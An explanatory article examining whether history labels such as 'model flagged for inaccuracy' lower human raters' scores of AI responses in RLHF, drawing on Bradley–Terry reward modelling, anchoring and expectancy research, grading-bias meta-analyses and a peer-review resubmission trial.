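# Do human raters score AI responses lower when told the model has been flagged or rejected before?

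## The question, and how AI responses are rated

Companies that build AI chat systems pay people to judge how good the systems' responses are, then train later versions on those judgements. Most of these raters, also called annotators or labellers, are contractors. They work from a screen that shows a user's prompt, one or two responses, and boxes to fill in.

Suppose two raters score the same AI answer to a question about why a bread dough failed to rise, using a scale from 1 to 7. One of them also sees a line above the answer that reads "Model recently flagged for inaccuracy." The question is whether the rater who sees that line tends to give a lower score than the one who doesn't, and if so, how much lower.

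A history label tells a rater that a model or response was previously flagged, was rejected or failed a check. The label effect is the difference in ratings of identical work caused only by what raters learn about it. As of December 2026, there seems to be no published experiment that measures the effect of history labels on ratings of AI responses. Such an experiment would tell one group of raters about earlier flags, tell another group nothing, and compare their scores for the same responses. The answer therefore has to rely on related evidence, such as a trial that told some peer reviewers about a paper's earlier rejection, and experiments that changed what people read about an AI system before using it.

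### From a response to a training signal

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes the usual process of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in four steps. First, raters rank a model's outputs by some criterion, such as harmfulness. Where several raters judged the same output, the developers combine their judgements. They then use the judgements to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which responses raters prefer and can score any response. Finally, they adjust the chat model to produce high-scoring responses more often.

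Raters judge responses in two main ways. An absolute rating is a score for one response on a fixed scale. A pairwise comparison is a choice of the better of two responses to the same prompt, often with a strength attached ("slightly better", "much better"). These judgements make up the preference data. Lambert writes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, that developers commonly train on comparisons and keep absolute ratings as side information. They can also turn ratings into comparisons by pairing the highest-rated response to a prompt with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. A label that lowers a response's absolute rating would then make it more likely to be the losing response in such a pair.

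Few companies publish how they collect this data. One of the fuller public accounts is *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), from the chip maker NVIDIA. It covers comparisons of responses from 17 models on more than 40,000 items, made by over 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions. Three to five raters judged each item independently. They rated each response on five aspects, using five-point scales, then compared the two responses on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero, and wrote a sentence or two to justify the choice. The guidelines described the source of the responses only as "different AI models".

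Because of how Wang and colleagues cleaned their data, a history label that sways one rater could remove a close comparison from reward model training. For each item, they kept the three comparison scores that agreed best, discarded the item if those three differed by more than two points, and rounded their average to a whole number. For example, three raters might each find the second response slightly better and give the item a 1. If a history label on that response moves one of them to −1, the average falls to a third and rounds to zero, and items at zero were not used to train the reward model. If the label moves all three to −1, the item stays in the training data, but with the first response as the winner.

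Other common checks would probably miss this too. Coyne lists two: comparing raters' answers with "gold" answers written by the designers, and measuring how far raters agree with one another. Measuring agreement identifies raters who differ from the others, but if every rater sees the same label, their ratings may all shift together without lowering agreement. Gold answers would reveal the shift only if raters saw the label on the gold items and the designers had judged those items without it.

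Not all training now relies on human scores. Many teams use ratings by AI judges, and Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, built a reward from machine-written checklists and automatic tests, with no human preference data. Any effect of labels on human raters would matter where developers still pay for human judgement. Wang and colleagues noted in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring specialists to provide it.

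### The Bradley–Terry formula

Most reward models for chat rest on a formula that turns the difference between two quality scores into the probability that a judge picks one response over the other. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, gives it in this form, where $r_i$ and $r_j$ are the scores of responses $i$ and $j$:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j)$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model. Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Two responses with equal scores are each chosen half the time. To fit a reward model, developers take many pairs in which a rater chose one response, $c$, and rejected the other, $r$, and adjust the model to minimize the average of $-\log \sigma(r_c - r_r)$. This trains the model to score the chosen response above the rejected one, with a large penalty when it scores the rejected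 response far above the chosen one.

As Lambert points out, this formula depends only on the differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score changes no probability. If both responses in a pair come from the same flagged model, and the label lowers both scores by the same amount, the label doesn't affect the comparison. But suppose only one of two equally good responses carries the label, and the label lowers its score by half a unit. That response then wins with probability $\sigma(-0.5)$, about 38%, instead of 50%.

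The reward model receives the prompt and the responses but not the label, so it can fit the 38% only by using differences in the text. If flagged responses share a feature, such as long bulleted lists, the model may learn to score that feature lower. If they share nothing visible, the label effect mostly adds noise. Absolute ratings have no such cancellation, so if the label leads raters to take half a point off every response, the full half point remains in the scores.

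### What a label refers to, and how it reaches a rater

Some history labels concern the response being rated, such as a notice that an earlier reviewer rejected it. Others concern the model's earlier outputs, such as a notice that the model failed a safety check last week, though nobody has examined the present answer. A third kind draws on the reputation of a named model or company, as when a rater learns that an answer comes from a chatbot that has had bad press. An earlier verdict on the same text is the most informative of these. A model's record provides only a base rate for judging the present answer, and a company's reputation is weaker evidence still.

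The rating interface is the best-documented route by which raters see such labels, though the documentation comes from research projects. In *Not What, But How* (2026), two annotators checked 150 AI responses for each AI judge under test. The spreadsheet hid the name of the model that wrote each response but showed the AI judge's verdict on it, which the annotators marked correct or incorrect. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators labelled the emotions in short texts, first with a model's labels in view and then without them. Agreement fell only slightly without the labels, but the work took about 50% longer, so the researchers went back to showing them. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) instead revealed the model's labels only after annotators had recorded their own judgement. The earlier verdicts in these projects were classifications. No public document shows a banner telling commercial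 raters that a model has been flagged, though one is easy to imagine.

People who review an item that has already been rated could also learn its history. For *HelpSteer* (2023), an older NVIDIA dataset, the vendor Scale AI gave every annotation at least two human reviews in addition to automated checks. Reviewers presumably saw the score in each annotation. If items that failed a check went into a separate queue, a rater could infer the failure from the queue alone, but the existence of such a queue is conjecture.

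In commercial work, the closest documented equivalent to telling raters about a model's history is the instructions for each batch of data. Lambert describes contracts under which a vendor delivers data weekly for about six weeks, following detailed instructions agreed with the buyer. A buyer whose model did badly in the second week would have a reason to mention it in the third week's instructions. Something similar happened with Google's chatbot Bard. According to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, at least seven confidential manuals described specific weaknesses in Bard, such as trouble with complex questions, and explained how contractors should deal with them. Some of the files still carried Google's branding, so contractors could have known whose model they were working on. The manuals' effect on scores is unknown. Fortune (2023) reported that Bard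 contractors had deadlines as short as three minutes for auditing an answer, which left them little time to form their own view.

A rater may know a model's reputation from news coverage, but can apply it only after working out which model wrote the response, either from a leaked name or perhaps from a recognisable style. The evidence on both comes from AI judges. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), Google's Gemini, acting as judge, preferred text labelled as the work of Anthropic's Claude about 11% of the time, which rose to 51% when the researchers swapped in false names. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight AI judges ranked answers to 200 medical questions and favoured their own model's answers even with all names hidden. Revealing the names reduced that bias by only about 8%, so the judges were probably responding to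 style. Human raters who read hundreds of responses a week may also learn to spot a model's style, but nobody has shown that this carries a bad reputation into their scores. Still, the possibility is a reason to doubt that removing names is enough for full blinding, which means keeping a rater from knowing where a response comes from or what happened to it before.

### Anchoring, expectancy and the size of an effect

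Psychologists have two main names for what a history label might do to a judgement. Anchoring is the pull of a judgement towards a value or verdict met beforehand. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), itself a test of AI judges, traces the idea to Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who found that people's numerical estimates drift towards a number they have just seen even when it carries no information. An example from *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) has the look of it. Three raters working alone all picked the chat response that the original participant had preferred, while three others, who saw an AI system's arguments and its verdict, all picked the other one. (The item appears there as an illustration of help going wrong, so it says nothing about how often this happens, and the arguments may have done the persuading.)

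An expectancy effect occurs when someone's expectations about the source of a piece of work change how they perceive it, search it for faults or score it. It can occur without an earlier score. Scientific American describes an experiment in which 300 people talked to the same mental-health chatbot after hearing that it had no motives, that its makers had trained it for empathy, or that it was manipulative and only acted nice to sell a service. What people had heard seemed to affect even the chatbot's output. This makes the result harder to apply to raters, because people in a conversation can steer the replies, while raters usually score finished text.

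Researchers often use Cohen's $d$ to compare results from different scales. It is the mean labelled rating minus the mean unlabelled rating, divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread) of the ratings. If ratings on a 1-to-7 scale have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a label that lowers the mean rating by 0.3 points has a $d$ of −0.2. The same 0.3-point drop would be a larger effect if the raters differed less from one another.

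A more intuitive measure is the probability that a randomly chosen labelled rating is higher than a randomly chosen unlabelled one, counting a tie as half. A probability of 50% means no effect. If the ratings are normally distributed with equal spread, the probability is $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A $d$ of −0.2 then gives 44%, −0.5 gives 36% and −0.8 gives 29%. This measure compares two people's ratings of the same text, so it differs from the Bradley–Terry probability, which applies when one judge chooses between two texts.

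*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest available experiment on this question. In it, 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot that was set up to take their side. Some saw a banner warning that the chatbot may validate users even when they are wrong, and that this harms relationships and well-being. People who saw the banner rated the responses lower than people who did not ($d$ = −0.14), which means a random rating from the banner group would be higher than one from the other group about 46% of the time. The effect was slightly smaller than 0.15, which the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect of interest. The banner described a tendency and did not mention a past flag, and the participants were users in a live chat, so the two groups did not read identical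 text. The result is therefore only a weak hint about the likely size of a label effect in raters.

### Three views of what a label does

Researchers and commentators disagree about how a bad record affects later judgements, and most of them were writing about other settings, such as peer review. Some expect a record of rejection to lower later scores even when the work is the same. Others expect raters to judge mainly the response itself, so that a label changes their scores little once they have read it. A third group regards a bad record as evidence about quality, which a rater who can't check every claim may reasonably use.

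## How a bad record could lower a score: anchoring and expectancy

Suppose the rater who saw "Model recently flagged for inaccuracy" gives the answer about bread dough a 4, while the rater who saw no label gives it a 5. The first rater could have reached the lower score in at least five ways. It matters which, because one might make her rating more accurate and the others mostly wouldn't.

A rater told that the model has been flagged or rejected before may have a low score in mind, something like a 3, before she reads the answer. If the answer is decent, she raises the score, but not by enough. This is anchoring in the strict sense used in *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (Liu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023), where people start from an initial value and adjust too little.

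She may have searched harder for faults. Few raters check every claim in an answer about dough, but one who expects an inaccuracy might look up the recommended water temperature. If the temperature is wrong, the label has helped her find a real error.

She may have read unclear passages less generously. "Leave it until it looks ready" could be sensible advice, since kitchens differ, or too vague to use. A rater who already distrusts the model is more likely to call the advice vague.

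The rater may have deferred to whoever flagged the model. That person might know something she doesn't, and agreeing is safer for a contractor whose employer checks how often raters agree.

Or the rater may have applied a stricter standard. She notices the same faults as her colleague and understands them the same way, but thinks that two small slips deserve a larger deduction when the model has a history of them. Liu and colleagues describe something similar in peer review, where reviewers may take off points because authors made a mistake, even one they have since corrected. Liu and colleagues treat this as a judgement of the authors, separate from anchoring.

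If only one of these routes were at work, the ratings should show it:

| Route | Written comments | Time spent | Errors found | Spread of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low start, too little adjustment | Much the same as without a label | Unchanged | Unchanged | Narrower, as all scores move towards one value |
| Search for faults | Longer, with more specific complaints | Longer | More, including real errors that other raters miss | Wider, as flawed responses drop and clean ones hardly move |
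| Harsher reading | Same passages, less generous interpretation | About the same | No more checkable errors, but more complaints about vagueness or tone | Drops mainly on ambiguous responses |
| Deference | Short, often repeating the label's wording | Shorter | Fewer | Two clusters, from raters who defer and raters who don't |
| Higher bar | Same faults, described as more serious | Unchanged | Unchanged | Similar spread around a lower average |

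These predictions are deductions, and real raters are probably affected in more than one of these ways. The most useful measures would be how long raters take and how many planted mistakes they catch. If raters told of a bad record work more slowly and catch more mistakes, they are searching for faults. If they work faster and catch fewer, they are probably deferring. Flawless responses would help too, since a fault search finds nothing in them and a harsh reader finds little to criticise. Lower scores on flawless responses would point to anchoring, deference or a stricter standard.

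Comments are weaker evidence, because people can settle on a score first and find reasons afterwards. *Interpretations and methods* (Jussim, Crawford and colleagues, 2016) cites research in which people produced convincing arguments for evaluations they had already made automatically.

In *Prior and Prejudice*, the closest experiment in peer review, Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues (2020) told some reviewers that a conference had already rejected the paper they were reviewing. The researchers named anchoring, deference to more experienced reviewers and selective acceptance of evidence as possible causes of any bias, but did not try to determine which was responsible. Most of what is known about each cause comes from older psychology experiments.

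### Anchors that carry no information

The classic demonstration of anchoring is in Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune, asked participants whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among participants who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

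A simple formula shows what this would mean for ratings. Let $q$ be the score a rater would give without an anchor, $a$ the anchor, and $w$ the strength of the pull, from 0 (none) to 1 (the rater just repeats the anchor). The score is then

$$s = q + w(a - q)$$

In the wheel experiment, anchors 55 points apart produced median estimates 20 points apart, so $w$ was about 0.36. Suppose a rater who would otherwise give a response a 5 learns that it scored 3 last time. With the same $w$, she would give it about 4.3.

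Raters' scores would probably drop less than that. Most people have only a rough idea of how many African countries belong to the United Nations, so they have little besides the wheel's number on which to base an estimate, while a rater can base a score on the whole response.

The formula also implies that anchoring raises scores that would otherwise fall below the anchor. A response that would have earned a 2 gets about 2.4 when the rater sees the same "scored 3 last time". If the anchor pulls all raters equally strongly, the standard deviation of their scores is multiplied by $1-w$, falling from 1.5 points to a little under 1.

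An anchor can also come from the judge's own half-finished work. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. The median answer was 2,250 among students who saw it written as 8 × 7 × 6 and so on down to 1, but 512 among those who saw the same numbers in ascending order, presumably because their first few steps gave them a smaller number to start from. The right answer is 40,320. Raters who have only a few minutes for each answer still have more time than those students did, but they too may judge the whole answer from its first few lines.

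Anchoring has held up well as a general finding. Liu and colleagues cite demonstrations of it in answers to factual questions, legal judgements, purchases, forecasts and negotiations, although their trial found no anchoring when reviewers revised their own first scores. It is less clear how far anchoring affects careful judgements of a text. Stelmakh and colleagues point out that reviewing is slow, analytical work, which might override a bias that affects quick guesses.

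### Labels and ambiguous evidence

Darley and Gross (1983), in *A Hypothesis-Confirming Bias in Labeling Effects*, ran the best-known experiment on how a label changes the way people judge ambiguous work. They asked 70 Princeton students to judge the school level of Hannah, a nine-year-old fourth grader.

Some students saw only a film of Hannah's surroundings and a fact sheet about her parents. She lived either among large suburban houses, with a lawyer and a freelance writer as parents, or among run-down two-family homes, with a meat packer and a seamstress as parents. Other students saw one of these films and then a second film, identical for everyone, in which Hannah answered 25 test questions. She got some easy questions wrong and some hard ones right, and her attention came and went. A control group saw only the test and placed her, on average, close to her real grade.

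Students who saw only the background film also placed Hannah close to her real grade, whichever version they had seen. They often declined to judge, ticking "insufficient information" on 43% of the items about her traits and skills, compared with 22% among students who had also seen the test. Students who saw the test film disagreed more about her grade, even though the film gave them all the same evidence. Those who believed Hannah was well-off placed her above her grade, and those who believed she was poor placed her below it.

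Darley and Gross concluded that people treat a weak label as a hypothesis. People withhold judgment until they have evidence to test it against, and then test it in a way that tends to confirm it.

Their follow-up questions are the most useful part for telling the routes apart. Students who expected Hannah to do well recalled her answering 94% of the easy questions correctly, against 79% among students who expected her to do badly. For moderately difficult questions it was 69% against 53%, and for hard ones there was no real difference. So expectations changed which successes and failures people remembered, and also how they interpreted her behaviour. For example, the poorer Hannah was said to have "difficulty accepting new information", and the richer Hannah to be able to "apply what she knows to unfamiliar problems".

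Expectations also affected how hard students thought the test was. Those who expected a good performance placed it at a late fourth-grade level (4.8), while those who expected a bad one placed it almost a year lower (3.9). Mixed results are less impressive on an easier test. A rater who distrusts a model might likewise decide that a question about bread was simple and that a passable answer deserves little credit.

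How well this carries over depends on the type of history label. Darley and Gross contrast Hannah's background with information that people regard as valid, such as test results and expert judgements, and assume people apply valid information automatically. A model's general record is a bit like Hannah's neighbourhood, while an expert's rejection of the specific response being rated is much closer to a test result. Such a rejection might lower the score of even a clear answer.

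Each of the four main groups had only 15 students and, more seriously, the finding may not replicate. In a 2015 article quoted by Econlib, Claire Lehmann reports that two attempts at exact replication failed and found the opposite pattern, with people relying on the stereotype when they knew nothing else about the girl and dropping it once they knew more. If that is the true pattern, labels should matter least to raters who read the response properly.

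The type of scoring may matter too. *The Effects of Trait Labels on Teacher Evaluations of Target Behaviors*, Fogel's laboratory study of teachers, found that a label attached to a child affected some of the teachers' evaluations but not their scoring of academic work. Fogel suspected that global rating scales leave more room for bias than direct observation or samples of work. If so, a bad record may affect a 1-to-7 rating of overall quality, which is a global scale, more than a count of factual errors, which is closer to marking a test.

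### Counting faults

Psychologists often cite Hastorf and Cantril (1954) as evidence that expectations change how many faults people see. Students from Dartmouth and Princeton watched a film of a football game between their universities in which players on both sides had broken bones. Both groups counted slightly over four infractions by the Princeton team. Dartmouth students counted about the same number by their own team, but Princeton students counted nearly ten by the Dartmouth team.

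Jussim and colleagues think people have made far too much of this, including Hastorf and Cantril, who wrote as though the two groups had watched different games. Even a short game has about 60 plays, so a difference of six infractions means the groups agreed about at least 90% of what Dartmouth did, and at least 95% of what both teams did.

That seems right as a reply to the claim about different games. It is less reassuring about ratings, because a score often depends on the faults. Two raters may agree about 54 of the 60 sentences in a long response, but if one finds six more errors than the other, they won't give it the same score. A better reason to doubt the comparison is that the students were partisans, with each side accusing the other of dirty play, while most raters have no side to support.

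### Deferring to an earlier verdict

An experiment by Teplitskiy and others (2019), described by Stelmakh and colleagues, gives direct evidence that experts move their scores towards other people's. Medical school faculty scored grant applications and then saw scores attributed to other anonymous reviewers. The researchers had drawn these scores at random, either above or below the reviewer's own. Forty-seven percent of the reviewers changed their scores, and all but one of the changes went towards the invented scores.

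The reviewers had formed their own view before seeing the other scores, so this was not the usual kind of anchoring. They also may not have changed their minds about the applications. Grant reviewers are generally supposed to reach a consensus, and they may have moved closer to the others to make the scores more consistent, as Stelmakh and colleagues note, who removed the discussion stage from their own trial for this reason. Liu and colleagues mention a trial at a machine learning conference that tested for herding among reviewers discussing papers and found no evidence of it.

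Raters normally work alone, which should weaken the pressure to agree. But a contractor who believes somebody will compare her score with the earlier verdict has a reason to stay close to it, whatever she thinks of the response. Researchers could test for this by varying who raters are told did the flagging. Deference should be stronger after a flag from a senior expert than after one from an anonymous user, while pure anchoring should occur even when people know the anchor is a random number from a spun wheel.

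### The teacher experiment and its critics

The most famous study of expectations is one of the least relevant to raters, although people often cite it as proof that labels matter. In the 1960s, Rosenthal and Jacobson told teachers at a Californian elementary school that a test had identified pupils who were about to make rapid intellectual progress, but they had chosen those pupils at random. *Pygmalion in the Classroom* reports that after a year the 65 chosen pupils had gained 12.2 IQ points on average, against 8.4 for the 255 others.

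Almost all of the difference came from the youngest children. The chosen first-graders gained 15.4 points more than their classmates and the chosen second-graders 9.5 points more, but those two grades included only 19 chosen children in total. In the third, fifth and sixth grades, the difference was about zero.

In a scathing review, *Unfinished Pygmalion*, Snow (1969) pointed out that the test had no norms for IQs below 60, yet some groups of first-graders had average reasoning scores far below that before the experiment began. One child's reasoning IQ went from 17 to 148, and then to 110. The teachers had given the tests themselves. They also couldn't remember the names on the lists and said they had barely glanced at them, so it is hard to see how the lists could have changed their behaviour for a year.

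Repeat studies have had mixed results at best. Rosenthal and Jacobson report in a footnote that a repeat in two Midwestern schools found no advantage in total IQ. The reasoning scores there contradicted the original result, because boys gained from high expectations and girls did worse, whereas girls had gained at the first school. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies in the Classroom* (2021) reports that Jussim and Harber counted only slightly over a third of the replications as positive. In their own review, *Teacher expectations and self-fulfilling prophecies* (2005), Jussim and Harber accept that teachers' expectations can have real but typically small effects, and add that expectations may predict pupils' results mainly because teachers are often right.

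Critics and advocates now nearly agree on how much teacher expectations affect IQ. According to Jussim's chapter *The Once Raging and Still Smoldering Pygmalion Controversy*, critics think the effect is zero and advocates think it is very small, with a correlation never consistently much above 0.2. A correlation of 0.2 is equivalent to a Cohen's $d$ of about 0.4.

Even a large effect on IQ would be weak evidence about raters. Darley and Gross distinguish two ways an expectation can seem to come true. In behavioural confirmation, the judge treats a person differently and the person changes in response. In cognitive confirmation, only the judge's perception changes. Rosenthal and Jacobson were looking for behavioural confirmation, since they expected the teachers to bring about real progress. Finished text can't change in response to a rater, so only cognitive confirmation applies to raters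 who score it. The teachers had also heard good news about their pupils, so the experiment didn't test the effect of a bad record.

A later meta-analysis, *Magnitude of Teacher Expectancy Effects on Pupil IQ* (Raudenbush, 1984), combined 18 experiments and found a mean $d$ of only 0.11, with individual results ranging from −0.13 to 0.55. When Raudenbush gave larger studies more weight, he found no overall effect. But the effect depended strongly on how long teachers had known the pupils when researchers gave them the false information. It was largest when they had barely met and close to zero after a few weeks. After he adjusted for the curve in this relationship, timing accounted for 59% of the variation between studies. In one experiment late in the school year, 61% of the teachers said afterwards that they had never expected the chosen children to improve.

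The likely explanation is that people discount new information that conflicts with what they already know about someone. If raters behave the same way, a label should affect them more when they see it before reading the response than after. The teacher experiments don't show how much of the response a rater would have to read before the label's effect weakened.

### Bias in grading

Marking student essays is much more like rating AI responses, because the work is finished and the grader only has to score it. *Bias in grading* (Malouff and Thorsteinsson, 2016) combined 23 analyses from 20 studies, with 1,935 graders in total. In each study, graders learned something about a student besides their performance on the task, such as their race, an education-related deficiency, an unattractive appearance or, most relevantly here, poor past work.

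The average effect was $g$ = 0.36. (Hedges' $g$ is Cohen's $d$ with a small correction for sample size.) If scores on a 1-to-7 scale have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, that is a difference of about half a point. A randomly chosen grade from the disadvantaged group would be higher than one from the comparison group about 40% of the time. The effect is about two and a half times that of the chatbot warning banner that Ibrahim and colleagues tested.

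The 0.36 is the best single number available for the expectancy effect, but it doesn't measure what a history label would do. It averages over very different kinds of information, and a grader's reaction to a student's race or looks may have little in common with a rater's reaction to a model's error record. Malouff and Thorsteinsson found no kind of information with a significantly larger effect than the others, but with only 20 studies divided among the kinds, they could easily have missed differences large enough to matter.

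Darley and Gross compared a good background with a bad one, and a gap measured this way includes any bonus from the good information as well as any penalty from the bad. Raters who see no history label are in a neutral position, so the gap between their scores and those of raters told that the model had been flagged or rejected would probably be smaller.

Malouff and Thorsteinsson treat the information as irrelevant to the grade, which is reasonable for a student's appearance but debatable for a record of past errors.

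### Why a label could raise scores

A bad record could also raise scores. Stelmakh and colleagues didn't specify a direction in their hypothesis, since a reviewer might assume that the authors had revised a rejected paper and that it was now better than a first submission. Raters could similarly assume that the company had improved a flagged model, especially if the label is a few weeks old and they know that the company updates its models often.

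A bad record could also raise a score through contrast. Someone who expects a bad answer and gets a good one may give it a 7 where an unprepared rater would give a 6. *Nature of Stereotypes* (1987) derives a similar prediction about people. It discusses a theory that judges who think about a group in fewer dimensions rate its members more extremely, in both directions. White judges should therefore rate upper-class Black people who speak standard English extremely favourably. The higher rating depends on the person clearly exceeding the low expectation, so a contrast effect should appear on excellent responses and not on mediocre ones.

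A similar result could occur if raters expect less of a model with a bad record. A rater might think "that's good, for a model that keeps getting things wrong" and score the response against the model's record instead of other answers. Clear scoring instructions should limit this. If the guidelines say that a 5 means "correct with minor omissions", raters have little room to adjust the score for the model's record.

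Sympathy is the most speculative of these reasons. A rater might think the earlier verdict was unfair, or overcorrect for fear of being prejudiced. People feel sorry for authors and pupils who have been rejected repeatedly, but it's less obvious that they feel sorry for a chatbot, and there seems to be no experiment on whether raters do.

If labels lower the scores of mediocre responses and raise those of excellent ones, the average effect could be close to zero even though raters are reacting strongly. An experiment that used only mediocre responses would miss the increase for excellent ones.

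Companies that check their own records could also see ratings rise after a model is flagged, even if the label had no effect on raters. Tversky and Kahneman describe flight instructors who noticed that trainees usually did worse after praise and better after harsh criticism, and concluded that criticism works. But an unusually bad landing is partly bad luck, so the next one will probably be better whatever the instructor says. Similarly, a company that flags a model after its worst week will probably see better ratings the following week, whether or not it tells the raters.

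### A number or a verdict

Most anchoring research applies to labels like "scored 3 last time", but not to labels like "flagged last time". *Judgment under Uncertainty* describes people as usually adjusting from an anchor "in numerical prediction when a relevant value is available". A rater can start from a 3 and adjust because it is a value on her own scale, but she can't do the same with "flagged" because it isn't a value on any scale.

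A rater could translate a verdict such as "flagged" into a number. She might reason that reviewers flag only responses they would score 3 or lower, and start from there. But another rater may take a flag to mean a 1, and a third may assume that an automatic filter often flags good answers. Because their starting points differ, their scores needn't cluster as they would around a shared number. The label "scored 3 last time" also ought to raise the score of a response that deserves a 1, whereas few raters would score a terrible answer higher because somebody had flagged it. Terrible responses are therefore a good test of whether a verdict works as an anchor.

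A verdict can also include a reason. A rater who sees "flagged for inaccuracy" knows to check the facts, and one who sees "flagged for rudeness" knows to look again at the tone. A rater who sees only a number knows how bad the response supposedly was but not where to look. So a verdict with a reason seems more likely to lower scores by making raters search for faults or read more harshly, and a number by making them adjust too little from it. For verdicts, the experiments on Hannah and on grading are then a better guide than the wheel of fortune experiment, even though anchoring is the better-established finding.

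In the trial by Stelmakh and colleagues, reviewers learned only that a named conference had rejected the paper. They weren't given a score or a reason, so they must have come up with any low number they started from themselves.

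## The view that a record of rejection lowers later scores

Researchers who take this view expect people to score a piece of work lower once they learn that someone else has rejected it, even if they read it carefully. Their best evidence comes from scientific peer review. Reviewers usually know the subject, have days or weeks to read a paper and must explain their scores in writing, so they should be hard to sway. If one line about an earlier rejection still lowers their scores, carelessness can't be the whole explanation.

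Stelmakh and colleagues also have reason to worry about the effect, because a good paper can be rejected through bad luck. They cite several experiments in which reviewers of the same manuscript agreed very little. If the next reviewers learn of the rejection and mark the paper down for it, a second rejection becomes more likely.

### The resubmission trial

Stelmakh and colleagues ran their trial alongside reviewer recruitment for the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). They invited master's students and junior PhD students, mostly from five leading US universities, to review one paper each, and promised to invite students who wrote good reviews to join the conference's reviewers. The offer was genuine, but the researchers deceived the participants by not telling them that the exercise was also meant to measure how news of a past rejection affects a review. Participants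 who knew this might have deliberately ignored the news.

The 19 papers were unpublished machine learning manuscripts. None had been submitted to a conference that publishes its list of rejected submissions, so participants couldn't look up a paper's real history. Participants said which papers they would like to review, and almost all got one they wanted.

Every paper had a short author checklist on its first page. For a randomly chosen half of the participants, the checklist listed only whether the authors had submitted their code. For the other half, it also listed a rejection from NeurIPS 2019, another leading machine learning conference. The researchers used a checklist because announcing a rejection on its own would have looked odd in a recruitment exercise. Everyone in the second group saw the notice whichever paper they had, so it didn't indicate how good that paper was compared with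 the others.

Of the 187 people who received a paper, 134 returned a review. The researchers excluded one reviewer who had misread the instructions and rejected a paper in one line for breaking the page limit. That left 65 reviewers who had seen the rejection notice and 68 who hadn't.

For each paper, Stelmakh and colleagues subtracted the average score without the notice from the average score with it, then averaged these differences over all the papers:

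$$\tau = \frac{1}{19}\sum_{i=1}^{19}\left(\bar{X}_i^{\text{notice}} - \bar{X}_i^{\text{no notice}}\right)$$

This compares reviewers only with others who read the same paper, so a weak paper can't distort the result by happening to get more reviewers from one group. The researchers used a permutation test to find out how easily chance could produce such a difference. They randomly shuffled each paper's reviewers between the two groups 10,000 times, keeping the group sizes the same, and recalculated $\tau$ each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that gave a difference at least as large as the real one, in either direction.

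Reviewers who saw the notice gave overall scores 0.78 points lower on a 10-point scale. The results for all six questions were:

| Question | Scale | Difference | 95% interval | p-value | Probability of superiority (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 1–10 | −0.78 | −1.30 to −0.24 | 0.036 | 0.42 (0.32 to 0.52) |
| Quality | 1–5 | −0.46 | −0.69 to −0.23 | 0.005 | 0.37 (0.27 to 0.46) |
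| Clarity | 1–5 | −0.44 | −0.68 to −0.19 | 0.022 | 0.43 (0.34 to 0.52) |
| Significance | 1–5 | −0.36 | −0.61 to −0.10 | 0.037 | 0.43 (0.35 to 0.50) |
| Originality | 1–5 | −0.21 | −0.40 to −0.03 | 0.105 | 0.41 (0.32 to 0.50) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 1–5 | −0.01 | −0.20 to 0.17 | 0.902 | 0.50 (0.42 to 0.59) |

A probability of superiority below 0.50 means that reviews with the notice tend to have lower scores than reviews of the same paper without it.

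Quality scores fell the most, and originality scores fell so little that chance could explain it. This roughly fits the idea that reviewers took the rejection as a sign that something was wrong with the work, since a flawed paper can still contain a new idea. Reviewers' confidence in their scores didn't change, but 122 of the 133 rated it 3 or 4 out of 5, which left little room for a difference to show. Stelmakh and colleagues suspect that people hoping for an invitation avoided sounding too sure or too unsure. The result is therefore only weak evidence that the notice made reviewers harsher without making them surer.

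With six questions, one or two small p-values could occur by chance. A strict (Bonferroni) correction would require a p-value below about 0.008, and only the result for quality meets that threshold. The correction is probably too strict here, because the questions overlap heavily and the overall score is the natural one to check first. Still, the evidence for a drop in quality scores is stronger than the evidence for a drop in overall scores.

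### How large the drop is

Stelmakh and colleagues also report a scaled effect of −0.17 for the overall score. That number isn't comparable to the 0.36 that Malouff and Thorsteinsson found for grading bias.

Where an ordinary Cohen's $d$ uses the standard deviation of the actual scores, Stelmakh and colleagues used the largest one that a 10-point scale allows, which would occur only if half of the scores were 1 and half were 10:

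$$\frac{-0.78}{\sqrt{(10-1)^2/4}} = \frac{-0.78}{4.5} \approx -0.17$$

They did so to avoid exaggerating the effect, because the papers had different numbers of reviews and so different amounts of noise. Real scores are much less spread out than that. With a standard deviation of 2 points, for example, the ordinary $d$ would be −0.39.

The probability of superiority also gives an estimate of an ordinary $d$. If scores are roughly normal, a probability of 0.42 corresponds to a $d$ of about −0.29, which is close to the figure for grading and about twice the effect of the chatbot warning banner. This estimate is very uncertain, because the interval for the probability, 0.32 to 0.52, corresponds to a $d$ anywhere from −0.66 to 0.07. That range includes zero, whereas the interval for the difference in points excludes it.

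The two measures can disagree because the probability counts only which of two scores is higher, while the average also depends on by how much. A few very low scores from reviewers who saw the notice would affect the average more, so some reviewers may have reacted strongly and others hardly at all. For quality, both measures exclude zero.

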